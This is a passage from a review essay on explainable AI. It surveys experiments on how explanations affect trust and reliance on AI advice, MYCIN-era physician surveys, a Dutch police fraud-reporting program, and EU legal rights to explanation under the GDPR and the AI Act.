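Winikoff also tested how people react to the contrastive explanations that his algorithm produces. He recruited participants online and randomly assigned them to get full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Everyone read about six situations, three with a robot that makes pancakes and three with a search-and-rescue drone. In one, the robot mixes the ingredients by hand. The full explanation was that it wanted to make pancake mix, wanted to make pancakes and did not have a mixer. The contrastive explanation gave only the last of these reasons.

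After each situation, participants said whether they trusted the system and whether it had done what it should. After the third situation with each system, they filled in a longer questionnaire on trust, with answers from 1 to 5. The median scores were:

| | Contrastive explanation | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 |
| Drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 |

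People who got contrastive explanations trusted both systems significantly more than people who got full ones. (Elsewhere in the paper, the two medians for full explanations are swapped, but they are the lowest either way.) Neither group differed significantly from the people who got no explanation. The difference between the two groups may be because contrastive explanations raised trust, full explanations lowered it, or both.

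Full explanations did have one clear drawback. In two situations, the pancake flipped with a spatula and the drone that flew off to charge instead of guiding a rescuer, people who read them were less convinced that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. These were also the two situations in which participants significantly preferred the full explanation when they later compared the two kinds side by side, so judging by preference alone would have favoured the version that left people less convinced.

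Winikoff suspects that explanations reduce trust when they are too long or complex. For the drone, the content may also have reduced trust. In the last two situations, the drone had agreed to deliver supplies, but one reason given in the full explanation was that it had "a task to guide the first responder". The contrastive explanation left this out. Participants filled in the questionnaire about the drone just after reading those explanations, so some may have rated it lower because it seemed to confuse its tasks.

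The sample is another reason for caution. Winikoff analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after removing 30 people who failed at least one attention check and 27 more whose short and long answers about trust did not match. Because the second filter depends on trust, the outcome he was comparing, it could have biased the result. The difference for the drone was only just significant, with a p-value of 4.2%. A strict correction for testing two systems would lower the threshold to 2.5%, and only the result for the pancake robot meets it.

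People who trusted technology more in general also tended to have more trust in the robot (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match) and the drone (0.38).

The experiment cannot show whether explanations improve calibration. Winikoff describes the system as trustworthy and counts higher trust as a success. No situation was designed to show the system making a mistake, so an explanation that made people trust everything would score best. Participants also had no advice to accept or reject. The experiment could test calibration by including some bad decisions, such as a drone abandoning the rescuer when its battery is nearly full. A good explanation should then make people trust the system less.

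### More agreement, right or wrong

In experiments on reliance, people get advice from a program on many cases, and some of it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) sorts the results by whether a person with a program does better than either would alone, which is called complementary performance. In one group of experiments, explanations improved people's decisions, but the program alone would have done better. It was much more accurate than the participants, so they could have improved just by agreeing with it more often, as the loan officer did.

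Bansal and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this problem. They asked people to judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive and to answer law school questions. A person and a program working together did better than either alone, but Fok and Weld, two of the researchers, point out that this was also true when people saw only the advice and the program's confidence in it. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, summarises the same experiments more favourably, as an overall improvement on advice alone. He also reports that people accepted advice more readily when it came with an explanation, whether or not the explanation was accurate.

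One reason may be anchoring. Someone who sees an answer and a reason for it before thinking about the case tends to stay close to that answer. Fok and Weld also mention confirmation bias, in which people notice the parts of an explanation that fit what they already believe and explain away the rest. They cite research in which adding an explanation, whatever its quality, increased trust.

Several experiments used loans. Bauer and colleagues (2023) had participants decide whether to invest in borrowers, with advice that showed how much each of a borrower's characteristics had contributed to the prediction. Haag reports that these explanations changed how people weighed the information, which sometimes led them to accept wrong predictions and do worse than people who got the advice without them. Jakubik and colleagues (2022) found no significant difference in accuracy, but people who saw predicted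 outcomes as an explanation tended to follow the program, especially when it was wrong. In an experiment by Goyal and colleagues (2024), explanations generally improved decisions but also brought people closer to the model's biases. A bank that uses explanations to help its officers notice a rule about postcodes could therefore make them less likely to notice it.

Chiaburu and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify species of wild bees from photographs with help from an AI program. When the program showed similar photographs as explanations, people classified more bees correctly but also tended to trust the program blindly.

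Explanations can make people less likely to follow advice, as they did in a study by Kaptein and colleagues, cited by Winikoff, of a health app for children with diabetes. The researchers suspected that telling participants what they already knew had put them off. In an online experiment on picking edible mushrooms, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) found that explanations improved decisions and also helped people match their trust to the program's advice. A related experiment at an art festival also found better decisions, but no change in trust.

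The trust people report in a questionnaire can also differ from the trust they show in their choices. Wang and Ding (2024) asked participants whether a product would sell more than 10,000 units. According to Haag, sensible explanations made participants more accurate and more likely to agree with the program, but did not raise the trust they reported. Papenmeier and colleagues (2022) gave people who were judging offensive tweets either faithful explanations or random ones. Explanations did not improve their judgements, and the effect on trust depended on how accurate the model was and whether the researchers measured trust by questionnaire or by behaviour.

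### The cost of checking

People may accept wrong advice because they decided the explanation wasn't worth reading, not because they misunderstood it. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of working through a task against those of relying on the program.

Suppose catching a mistake is worth ten minutes of the loan officer's time, and one piece of advice in five is wrong. If a check always reveals a mistake, checking is worth two minutes per loan on average. If a check takes five minutes, she does better to accept the advice without checking it. If an explanation shortens the check to one minute, she does better to read the explanation and check. The bank could also pay her more for catching mistakes. If catching one is then worth thirty minutes to her, even a five-minute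 check is worthwhile.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 participants, who worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of using the explanation and the amount of money people could earn all affected how often they accepted wrong answers. The last study put a value on different explanations by adapting a method from psychology that measures how much pay people will give up to avoid mental effort.

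These results may explain why so many earlier explanations failed to reduce overreliance. If reading an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, people have little reason to read it. The effect of a rule trace on reliance therefore depends partly on how hard the trace is to read. An officer might check a three-line trace and ignore a thirty-line one, even if both are faithful and she could understand either.

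Researchers have also tried to make people think harder before they accept advice, an approach called cognitive forcing. Fok and Weld give the example of a program that presents evidence for and against several options without recommending one. Such systems take more time and effort to use, and people may like them less.

Showing people the evidence for and against an answer can reduce overreliance even when the program still recommends an answer. Reingold and colleagues (2024) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Haag reports that people who saw evidence both for and against the program's answer relied on wrong advice significantly less than people who saw only the supporting evidence. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the people who saw both sides may also have rejected more correct advice. Argument-based justifications, which give the case for and against a conclusion,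 might have a similar effect, though this experiment used highlighted words rather than formal arguments.

### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Suppose a program outputs that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the program draws the path, she can check it in seconds by tracing it. She can accept the answers whose paths reach the exit and work only on the mazes where the path runs into a wall. She can then do better than she would alone, even if the program makes more mistakes than she does.

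They compare the path to a certificate in computer science, a piece of information that makes a solution quick to check. For example, a program may need an extremely long time to find a way to colour a large map with three colours so that neighbours always differ, but it can check a proposed colouring by comparing each pair of neighbours once.

The check may work in only one direction. A path to the exit proves that the maze has a solution, but if the path hits a wall, the maze may still have one. The same explanation can also be useless for a slightly different question. Suppose a maze has three exits and the program claims that the left one is nearest. A path to that exit doesn't prove this, because another exit might be closer. Fok and Weld predict that people would benefit if the program drew the shortest path to each exit. They had not tested this, and people would still have to trust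 that each path was the shortest.

The usefulness of an explanation therefore depends on the question as well as the format. If a program answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that gives his birthplace in a trusted source, the reader can confirm the answer at once. But if it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still doesn't know whether the review is positive overall, and the one in Fok and Weld's example ends by calling the film terrible.

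To support the thesis, they list 29 results from earlier experiments, classified by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer:

| Could people verify the answer? | Results | Team beat both person and program |
|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | 3, all of them also without explanations |
| Yes | 5 | 5 |

Fok and Weld made the classification after the results were known, which makes a pattern easier to find. The five successes also involved tasks with definite answers (mazes, trivia, questions about Wikipedia and two sets of multiple-choice questions), while many of the failures involved predicting something uncertain, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. The type of task, rather than the explanation, could therefore account for much of the difference in results. The maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues are better evidence because they varied how hard the explanation was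 to use and kept the type of task the same.

When people cannot confirm an answer, an explanation may still help them spot a bad one. If a program diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to reject the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think this rarely improves decisions overall. A program can be wrong for a reason that sounds sensible, in which case the explanation doesn't reveal the error. It can also be right for a bad reason, and someone who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer. Even if she doesn't reject it, she has to solve the case from scratch, so she saves no time.

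Fok and Weld also conclude that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. For example, a person can check a path through a maze without knowing how the program found it. They accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over many decisions what a program can do.

### What a proof or a rule lets people check

The experiments Fok and Weld list used highlighted text, feature importance, similar examples, written reasons and paths through mazes. None used formal proofs, so extending the thesis to symbolic models requires argument.

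A formal proof can show that a conclusion follows from the rules and the facts. In some tasks, this is enough to verify the advice, because the rules determine whether it is right. For example, a nurses' rota is valid if it breaks none of the hospital's rules, and a nurse can check it against those rules regardless of any guesses the solver made. The thesis predicts that explanations will help with such tasks, as long as the check is short.

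For a loan, the right advice depends on whether the applicant would repay. The officer can verify that the rules refuse anyone with a low income and no steady job, but that doesn't tell her whether Ana is a bad risk. If she takes a correct proof of what the rules imply as evidence that the refusal was wise, she will accept wrong advice more readily.

The explanation can still help the officer find a wrong fact. If it gives "no steady job" as a reason but Ana's file contains a new employment contract, the officer knows the advice is based on outdated information. This resembles the case of the mark outside the lung, except that the officer can correct the fact and run the rules again.

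Some formal explanations are easier to check than others. If an explanation gives a minimal change and the new values, the loan officer can test the change by running the program once, for example to confirm that Ana would get a loan if she found a steady job. A sufficient reason is harder to check because it applies to everyone who shares certain facts. If the model has only four rules, the officer can check the reason by reading them, but with a large model she needs a solver and has to trust it. Showing that no solution exists is harder still. One valid rota proves that the nurses' shifts can be filled, but a failed attempt to write one doesn't prove that they can't be.

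### When good advice turns out wrong

Fok and Weld also criticise the usual definition of calibrated reliance, because it depends on outcomes that nobody can know in advance. Suppose two people submit identical loan applications and the program recommends lending to both. One repays and the other defaults. By that definition, the loan officer should have followed the program's recommendation in the first case and rejected it in the second, though she had no way to tell them apart.

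Explanations that come from rules cannot avoid this problem. Everyone with Ana's four facts gets the same refusal and the same sufficient reason, including people who would have repaid. The officer cannot identify those people from an explanation based only on those facts. She needs information that is not in the rules, such as that Ana starts a job next month. The explanation can only help her see where such information would matter.

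Fok and Weld propose judging the person's strategy instead. Reliance is appropriate if she follows the program when she can expect it to do better than she would, and follows her own judgement otherwise. If she is right 60% of the time and the program is right 99.999% of the time, she should follow it when she is unsure, and doing so is not a mistake even if the program turns out to be wrong.

If she bases her expectation only on past accuracy, she will always follow whichever of the two, herself or the program, did better, so together they cannot do better than that one alone. She can improve on this by recognising the kinds of cases in which the program fails, as experienced photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. Or she can learn that the program rarely approves a bad loan but often refuses a good one, and check only the refusals.

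Perfect reliance by the usual definition does not guarantee good decisions either. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes. Avery is right 80% of the time alone and Blake 50%. A program is right only 10% of the time, but both people can always tell when it is. They accept its answer in those cases and otherwise decide for themselves:

```
Avery:  0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82
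Blake:  0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55
```

Both rely on the program almost perfectly, yet Blake is wrong in 45% of cases. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to measure how well the person and the program do together. That avoids the problem with Blake, but accuracy alone would not have shown that the loan officer was accepting nearly everything. An experiment needs to report both the final decisions and how often people accepted right and wrong advice.

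### How a meta-analysis combines experiments

A meta-analysis pools the results of separate experiments. One experiment may measure correct answers about mushrooms and another about loans, so the first step is to convert each result to a common scale. Haag uses the standardised mean difference, which divides the difference between two groups by how much individual people vary:

```
g = J × (average with explanations − average without) / s
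```

Here *s* is the standard deviation pooled across the two groups, which measures how widely people's scores spread around their group's average. *J* is slightly less than 1 and corrects an overestimate that occurs in small samples. Suppose one group of loan officers averages 78 correct decisions, another averages 76, and *s* is 10. Ignoring the correction, the effect is 0.2.

The next step is to average the effects, giving more weight to the more precise experiments:

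```
pooled effect = sum of (w × g) / sum of w,   where w = 1 / (v + τ²)
```

For each experiment, *v* is the uncertainty that comes from its limited number of participants, and τ (tau) is how much the true effect varies between experiments. Suppose a small experiment finds an effect of 0.4 with *v* = 0.04, and a large one finds 0 with *v* = 0.01. If the true effect is the same everywhere, τ² is 0, the large experiment counts four times as much as the small one, and the pooled effect is 0.08. If τ² is 0.03, the large experiment counts less than twice as much, and the pooled effect is 0.15. Haag expected explanations to work differently in different tasks, so he used the version that includes τ².

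His search produced 786 distinct records. He selected 27 articles, containing 33 studies, from these records and from further searches through citations. Each study had to compare separate groups of people, show explanations during the task and measure whether decisions were correct. He left out studies in which people had to guess what a model would predict. Some studies compared several explanation groups with one control group, so he divided the control group between the comparisons to avoid counting the same people more than once.

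### What explanations add to advice

The two main results were:

| Comparison | Participants | Pooled effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanations against no advice | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanations against advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The interval gives the range of average effects that fit the data reasonably well. The first result is the combined benefit of the advice and the explanation, and the second is the benefit of the explanation alone. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would mean less than one extra correct decision in 100. Haag concludes that most of the improvement comes from the advice.

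Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study for risk of bias, which includes problems with how researchers assigned people to groups, excluded participants or selected results to report. In the comparison with advice alone, the effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The last two effects were significantly different from zero, but the low-risk effect was not. When Haag removed the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so it was no longer significant. But only four of the 33 studies had a high risk, so the 0.28 estimate is uncertain.

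Haag found no sign of publication bias, which arises when experiments with disappointing results stay unpublished. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) had earlier pooled nine articles and also found that explanations added little to advice alone, and the effect was not statistically significant. The two meta-analyses share some articles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

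Most of these explanations probably had small effects, although an average close to zero could also result from large benefits in some tasks and harm in others. In the comparison with advice alone, chance accounted for only about half of the variation between results, but five unusual results caused most of the rest. Without those five, the average effect was 0.10 and the results were fairly consistent.

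The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for explanations showing each feature's influence, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, which includes both a moderate harm and a moderate benefit. Haag also put Anchors in the counterfactual group, though he notes that they are the logical opposite of counterfactuals. Since Anchors approximate sufficient reasons and counterfactuals correspond to minimal changes, the average of −0.02 does not measure how well either kind works on its own.

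Haag can also disagree with Fok and Weld about whether an experiment succeeded, because they use different baselines. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) asked people to estimate the fat content of meals. Haag reports that people with explanations did better than people with advice alone. Fok and Weld count the result as a failure because the team did not beat both the person and the program. The loan officer would get the same two verdicts, since her 78 correct decisions are better than 76 but worse than 80.

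Haag pooled accuracy, so his results do not show how explanations affect calibration. The officer's accuracy rose by two points while the gap between her acceptance rates fell by more than twelve. A small average gain in accuracy could come from explanations that help people recognise bad advice or from explanations that make them accept more advice, good and bad. Haag also excluded groups that received random explanations, so his average does not show what happens when explanations are wrong.

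### How few experiments used rules

Only two of Haag's 27 articles describe explanations in the form of rules. Alufaisan and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict incomes and whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from a model. A program called Anchors produced the rules explaining this advice by fitting them to the model's outputs afterwards, so they did not come from a symbolic model. The advice improved people's accuracy, but adding the rules did not improve it significantly. People followed right advice more often than wrong advice, and the rules did not change this. The researchers suspected that participants had too much information to take in.

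Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) had people choose insulin doses for patients with diabetes. Some participants saw a rule that linked the patient's situation to the system's advice, and others saw similar past cases. Explanations made people rely on the advice more, but did not make them significantly more accurate. It is unclear from Haag's summary whether the system itself used the rules it displayed, so at most one of the 27 articles tested explanations from a symbolic model.

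The experiment on fat content also included deductive explanations, which reason from general statements and are closer to rules. Haag pooled only the results for similar examples. He reports that most of the studies used explanations fitted after the fact, and suggests comparing these with models that people can read directly when more experiments are available.

Fok and Weld cite two studies in which people's decisions did not differ significantly between a model that was readable in itself and one that was explained afterwards. In one of them, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people predicted apartment prices. The readable model was a weighted sum of each apartment's features, so this experiment did not test logical rules either.

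## Surveys, interviews, deployed systems and court cases

MYCIN's developers assumed that doctors would want explanations. In 1980 Edward Shortliffe, who had built the program, and Randy Teach asked doctors whether they did. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) is based on answers from 146 physicians, though the project's own history gives the number as 200. Of the 146, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were the 41% who replied from a random sample of 149 doctors connected with Stanford's medical school.

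The physicians rated 15 statements about what a consultation program should do, from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. These are some of the averages:

| The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions about diagnosis and treatment | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
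| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

The physicians rated explanation highest of the 15 statements. Teach and Shortliffe conclude that doctors will reject a program that gives dogmatic advice, however accurate its diagnoses, but the ratings don't fully support this. The physicians accepted that a program would sometimes be wrong, but nobody asked how much accuracy they would give up to get an explanation. They could agree with all 15 statements without having to choose between them. Nearly half had no experience with computers, so many were rating a kind of program they had never used.

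Their demands also changed after the course, which was taught by researchers who built such programs. The average rating across all 15 statements rose from 0.44 to 0.72, though only half of the participants filled in the second questionnaire. The order of the demands stayed the same.

Teach and Shortliffe recommend that programs justify their advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". Making explanations persuasive is risky, because in the experiments on reliance, persuasive explanations of wrong advice led people to accept it. A survey that gives respondents no advice cannot detect this effect.

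### How much detail people want about a credit decision

Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, had 280 people online rate actual explanations. The decisions came from a small neural network that predicted credit risk from German records and was right about two-thirds of the time. Each participant rated eight explanations of one type:

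- Plain explanations had the form "Because X, the prediction is P", with features chosen by LIME.
- Counterfactual explanations described how the applicant's features would have had to differ for the network to reach the opposite prediction.
- Complex counterfactual explanations added an "even if" clause, about a change that would leave the prediction the same.

Liedeker and colleagues conclude, from what they call preliminary results, that people value explanations of medium complexity most. More than 80% of participants found explanations with two or three features understandable, compared with under 75% for explanations with one. The share who thought the explanation had enough detail rose from about 35% for one feature to 50% for two and 60% for three. Counterfactuals were the most understandable type, by about five percentage points, but participants most often found enough detail in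 "even if" explanations.

A bank that followed these ratings might give worse explanations. Ben's past default is a sufficient reason by itself. Adding his low income to the letter would probably improve his rating of it, but he might then think the default alone would not have been enough.

Participants also could not check an explanation against the network, and LIME's explanations often fail such a check. Participants rated how accurate the prediction seemed and how plausible and satisfying the explanation was. The ontology users who preferred some explanation to none were likewise reporting what they found helpful. A developer can use such answers to predict which letters people will complain about, but not to determine which letters are true or lead to better decisions.

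### How people explain a worse plan

People may approve of whatever explanation they see. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by asking people to write their own explanations. They wanted to compare these explanations with a method for answering questions such as "Why did you use this truck instead of that one?"

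The method computes the best plan that uses the other truck. To find what makes one plan better than the other, it then removes details from the planning problem until the two plans are equally good, and gives the removed details as the explanation. Saribatur and colleagues' program instead looks for details that it can remove without changing the result.

In one of the study's tasks, a driver has to take meat to a butcher and cereal to a grocer. Driving from the depot to the grocer takes 10 minutes, from the grocer to the butcher 15, and from the depot straight to the butcher 20. Meat spoils after 21 minutes without refrigeration. A refrigerated truck can visit the grocer first and finish in 25 minutes, but an unrefrigerated truck has to visit the butcher first, which takes 35 minutes in total. If meat never spoiled, both trucks could take the shorter route, so the time limit on the meat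 explains the difference.

Krarup and colleagues use two measures to judge a removal:

```
convergence  = 1 − (gap between the plans afterwards) / (gap before)
perturbation = (change in the original plan's cost) / (original plan's cost)
```

If only driving time counts, removing the limit on the meat gives a convergence of 1 − 0/10 = 1 and a perturbation of 0/25 = 0, which is ideal. The perturbation measure is necessary because removing a constraint can close the gap by changing the original plan. In another task, people build houses and transport the materials by cart or train. The train takes longer overall, partly because it needs a rail. Without that requirement, the two plans would take equally long, but only because the planner would use the train in both.

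Twenty people answered eight questions each, which produced 160 explanations. Of these, 151 cited at least one detail that the method could remove. The explanations cited such details 265 times:

| Effect of removing the detail | Times cited |
|---|---|
| Closes the gap and leaves the original plan's cost unchanged | 127 |
| Closes the gap but makes the original plan cheaper | 32 |
| Closes part of the gap | 58 |
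| Does nothing to close the gap | 48 |

Almost one in five of the cited details therefore had nothing to do with the difference. In a task about a satellite, several people blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument. But the satellite can do this while it does other things, so this causes no delay. People's explanations can also be plausible but false, and a program that learned to explain by imitating them would pick up the same mistakes.

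Krarup and colleagues expected people to give a single cause, but only 71 of the 151 explanations did, and slightly more than half cited two or more. They still recommend minimal explanations as human-like, which does not follow from this result.

The study's evidence that people abstract as the algorithm does is also weaker than it might seem, because the researchers counted almost any mention of a condition or a duration as an abstraction. Someone who writes that the meat would spoil has named a cause, but need not have imagined meat that keeps forever. Krarup and colleagues also traced the source of each explanation's content, and only 0.4% of that content matched the plans that result from removing a detail. The study better supports the conclusion that people often name the same causes as the algorithm, however they arrive at them. People gave a cause in 123 of the 160 explanations,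 and in the other 37 they only described how the plans differed.

The significance tests treat the 160 explanations as independent, although each person wrote eight of them. Nobody tested whether reading the explanations helped other people understand the plans better.

### Reporting online fraud to the Dutch police

The Dutch police receive more than 40,000 reports of alleged online trade fraud a year. Bex (2023), an AI researcher who has worked on the police's software for handling them, notes that some are not about fraud, for example because the buyer received the wrong product or did not pay. Since September 2019, a program that the police developed with Utrecht University has helped people who file these reports online. The Dutch government's public register of algorithms describes it under the title *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud*.

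The person reporting the fraud fills in a form and writes what happened in their own words. The program extracts basic facts from the text, such as whether the person paid, and asks them to confirm each one. It then uses argument-based reasoning to apply a small set of legal rules, on points such as whether the buyer paid, whether the product arrived, how long the buyer waited and whether the seller deceived them. If a missing fact could matter, the program asks for it. Finally, it advises the person to file the report or take another step, such as contacting a legal help desk.

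The program can explain which legal rules led to a question, as MYCIN did when a doctor typed WHY. It can also explain why it doesn't need to ask something else. For instance, if the buyer never paid, the case is not fraud, so the program doesn't need to ask about delivery. The missing payment resembles a sufficient reason because it rules out fraud whatever happened to the parcel.

The confirmation step makes the explanation more reliable because the person who knows what happened can correct the facts before the system applies the rules. Software can misread free text, and a trace through the rules would then start from the wrong facts.

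The police commissioned TNO, a Dutch research organisation, to study whether people could understand and use the program, and followed its recommendations on language and design. In the Algorithm Register, the police also claim that the extra time people spend on the form is often made up later, because the police have fewer questions. This claim concerns the whole program. Even if reports became more complete after 2019, the explanations might have contributed nothing, because the program introduced new questions and advice at the same time. To measure the effect of the explanations, the police would have to switch them off for a randomly chosen share of users.

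*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) describes two survey experiments, with 717 and 1,005 participants, that tested explanations on a mock version of the program. In the first, participants given an explanation read how the program worked, why it had made its recommendation, or both. Any of these explanations increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. In the second, the researchers added instructions for getting the outcome the person wanted, which answers a "how to be that" question. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2021), an earlier summary of the experiments, describes the effect of adding these instructions as limited but real, and reports that the types of explanation in the first experiment differed little in their effect.

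One possible reason, according to the 2024 paper, is that people trust a government more when they see it trying to explain, whatever explanation it gives. If so, a false explanation might increase trust as much as a true one.

Everyone in these experiments saw the same recommendation, so the results cannot show whether explanations help people recognise a bad one. The police process every report that people file, whatever the real program advised, so when it wrongly advises a fraud victim not to file, the victim loses out only by following the advice. An explanation that makes people more likely to follow all advice would make these mistakes more harmful.

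### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, whom the court papers call CK, went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet objected that this was a trade secret. It had told CK little about how it reached her score, except that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

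The information the company gave her was apparently also false. According to the Viennese court that later heard the case, this information, including her score, showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had rated her as unable to afford the contract. An expert appointed by that court wanted the company to disclose the data it had used, the formula, and the value it had given her for each factor. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the company had told her the truth.

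The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice of the EU what the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Its main purpose is to let people give their view of the decision and contest it, so the explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. According to a summary of the ruling by MLex (2025), a legal news service, a company that thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret must inform an authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

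### Which explanations would satisfy the Court

If the four loan rules alone decided Ana's application, she would have this right against her bank. The trace "Rule 4 applied: refuse" would hardly satisfy it, because she could not tell from it which of her data mattered. The fuller trace with the failed tests might be acceptable for four rules, but such a trace for a rule base the size of MYCIN's would be the kind of step-by-step description that the Court rejected.

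A sufficient reason is a better candidate. "You have a low income and no steady job, and we refuse everyone with both" is short and true of the rules the bank applied. If Ana has just signed an employment contract, she can also see at once what to contest. An explanation from a surrogate model would be a weaker candidate, because the bank did not apply the surrogate's procedure.

But an explanation that gives one sufficient reason may leave out others, as in the letter to Ben that mentions his default but not the postcode rule. In the Court's view, people must be able to check that a company is processing their data lawfully, so this letter would probably be inadequate, even though everything in it is true.

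Any minimal change would reveal the postcode rule, because Ben cannot get a loan while he has that postcode. For profiling, the Court also mentioned a similar explanation as a possibility, telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. The bank would have to give the new values as well as the features. A minimal change still does not describe the procedure, so the safest letter would combine it with a sufficient reason.

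A symbolic model could also make the trade-secret problem easier to solve. The bank could submit its rules to the authority in confidence, and a solver could prove that the reason in Ana's letter is sufficient under them. The authority would not need other people's scores, because the proof covers every possible applicant. The authority would still have to verify that the bank actually used these rules.

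### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as the leasing industry's federation Leaseurope notes. Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 is not limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it should also cover a refusal by a loan officer who consulted such a system first.

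The organisation has to explain the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. A sufficient reason, a minimal change or a short, complete trace could help explain the main elements. None of them describes the system's role, because none includes what the loan officer did with the advice. She may have accepted it unread, or she may have refused Ana for a reason of her own. In the second case, a sufficient reason taken from the rules would accurately explain the program's output but give the wrong reason for the refusal.

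The Act may also exclude the simplest symbolic models. Its preamble leaves out systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and Ana's four rules could be such a system. A decision tree learned from past loans would be much more likely to count as AI.

It is also unclear when people can start to use the right. Under the Act's original timetable (2024), Article 86, like most of the Act, applies from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU published an amending law, the AI Omnibus. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Omnibus kept that general date but postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on this reading it already applies. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules for classifying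 a system as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027. Until a court settles the question, Ana would do better to rely on the GDPR, if the program decided her case on its own.
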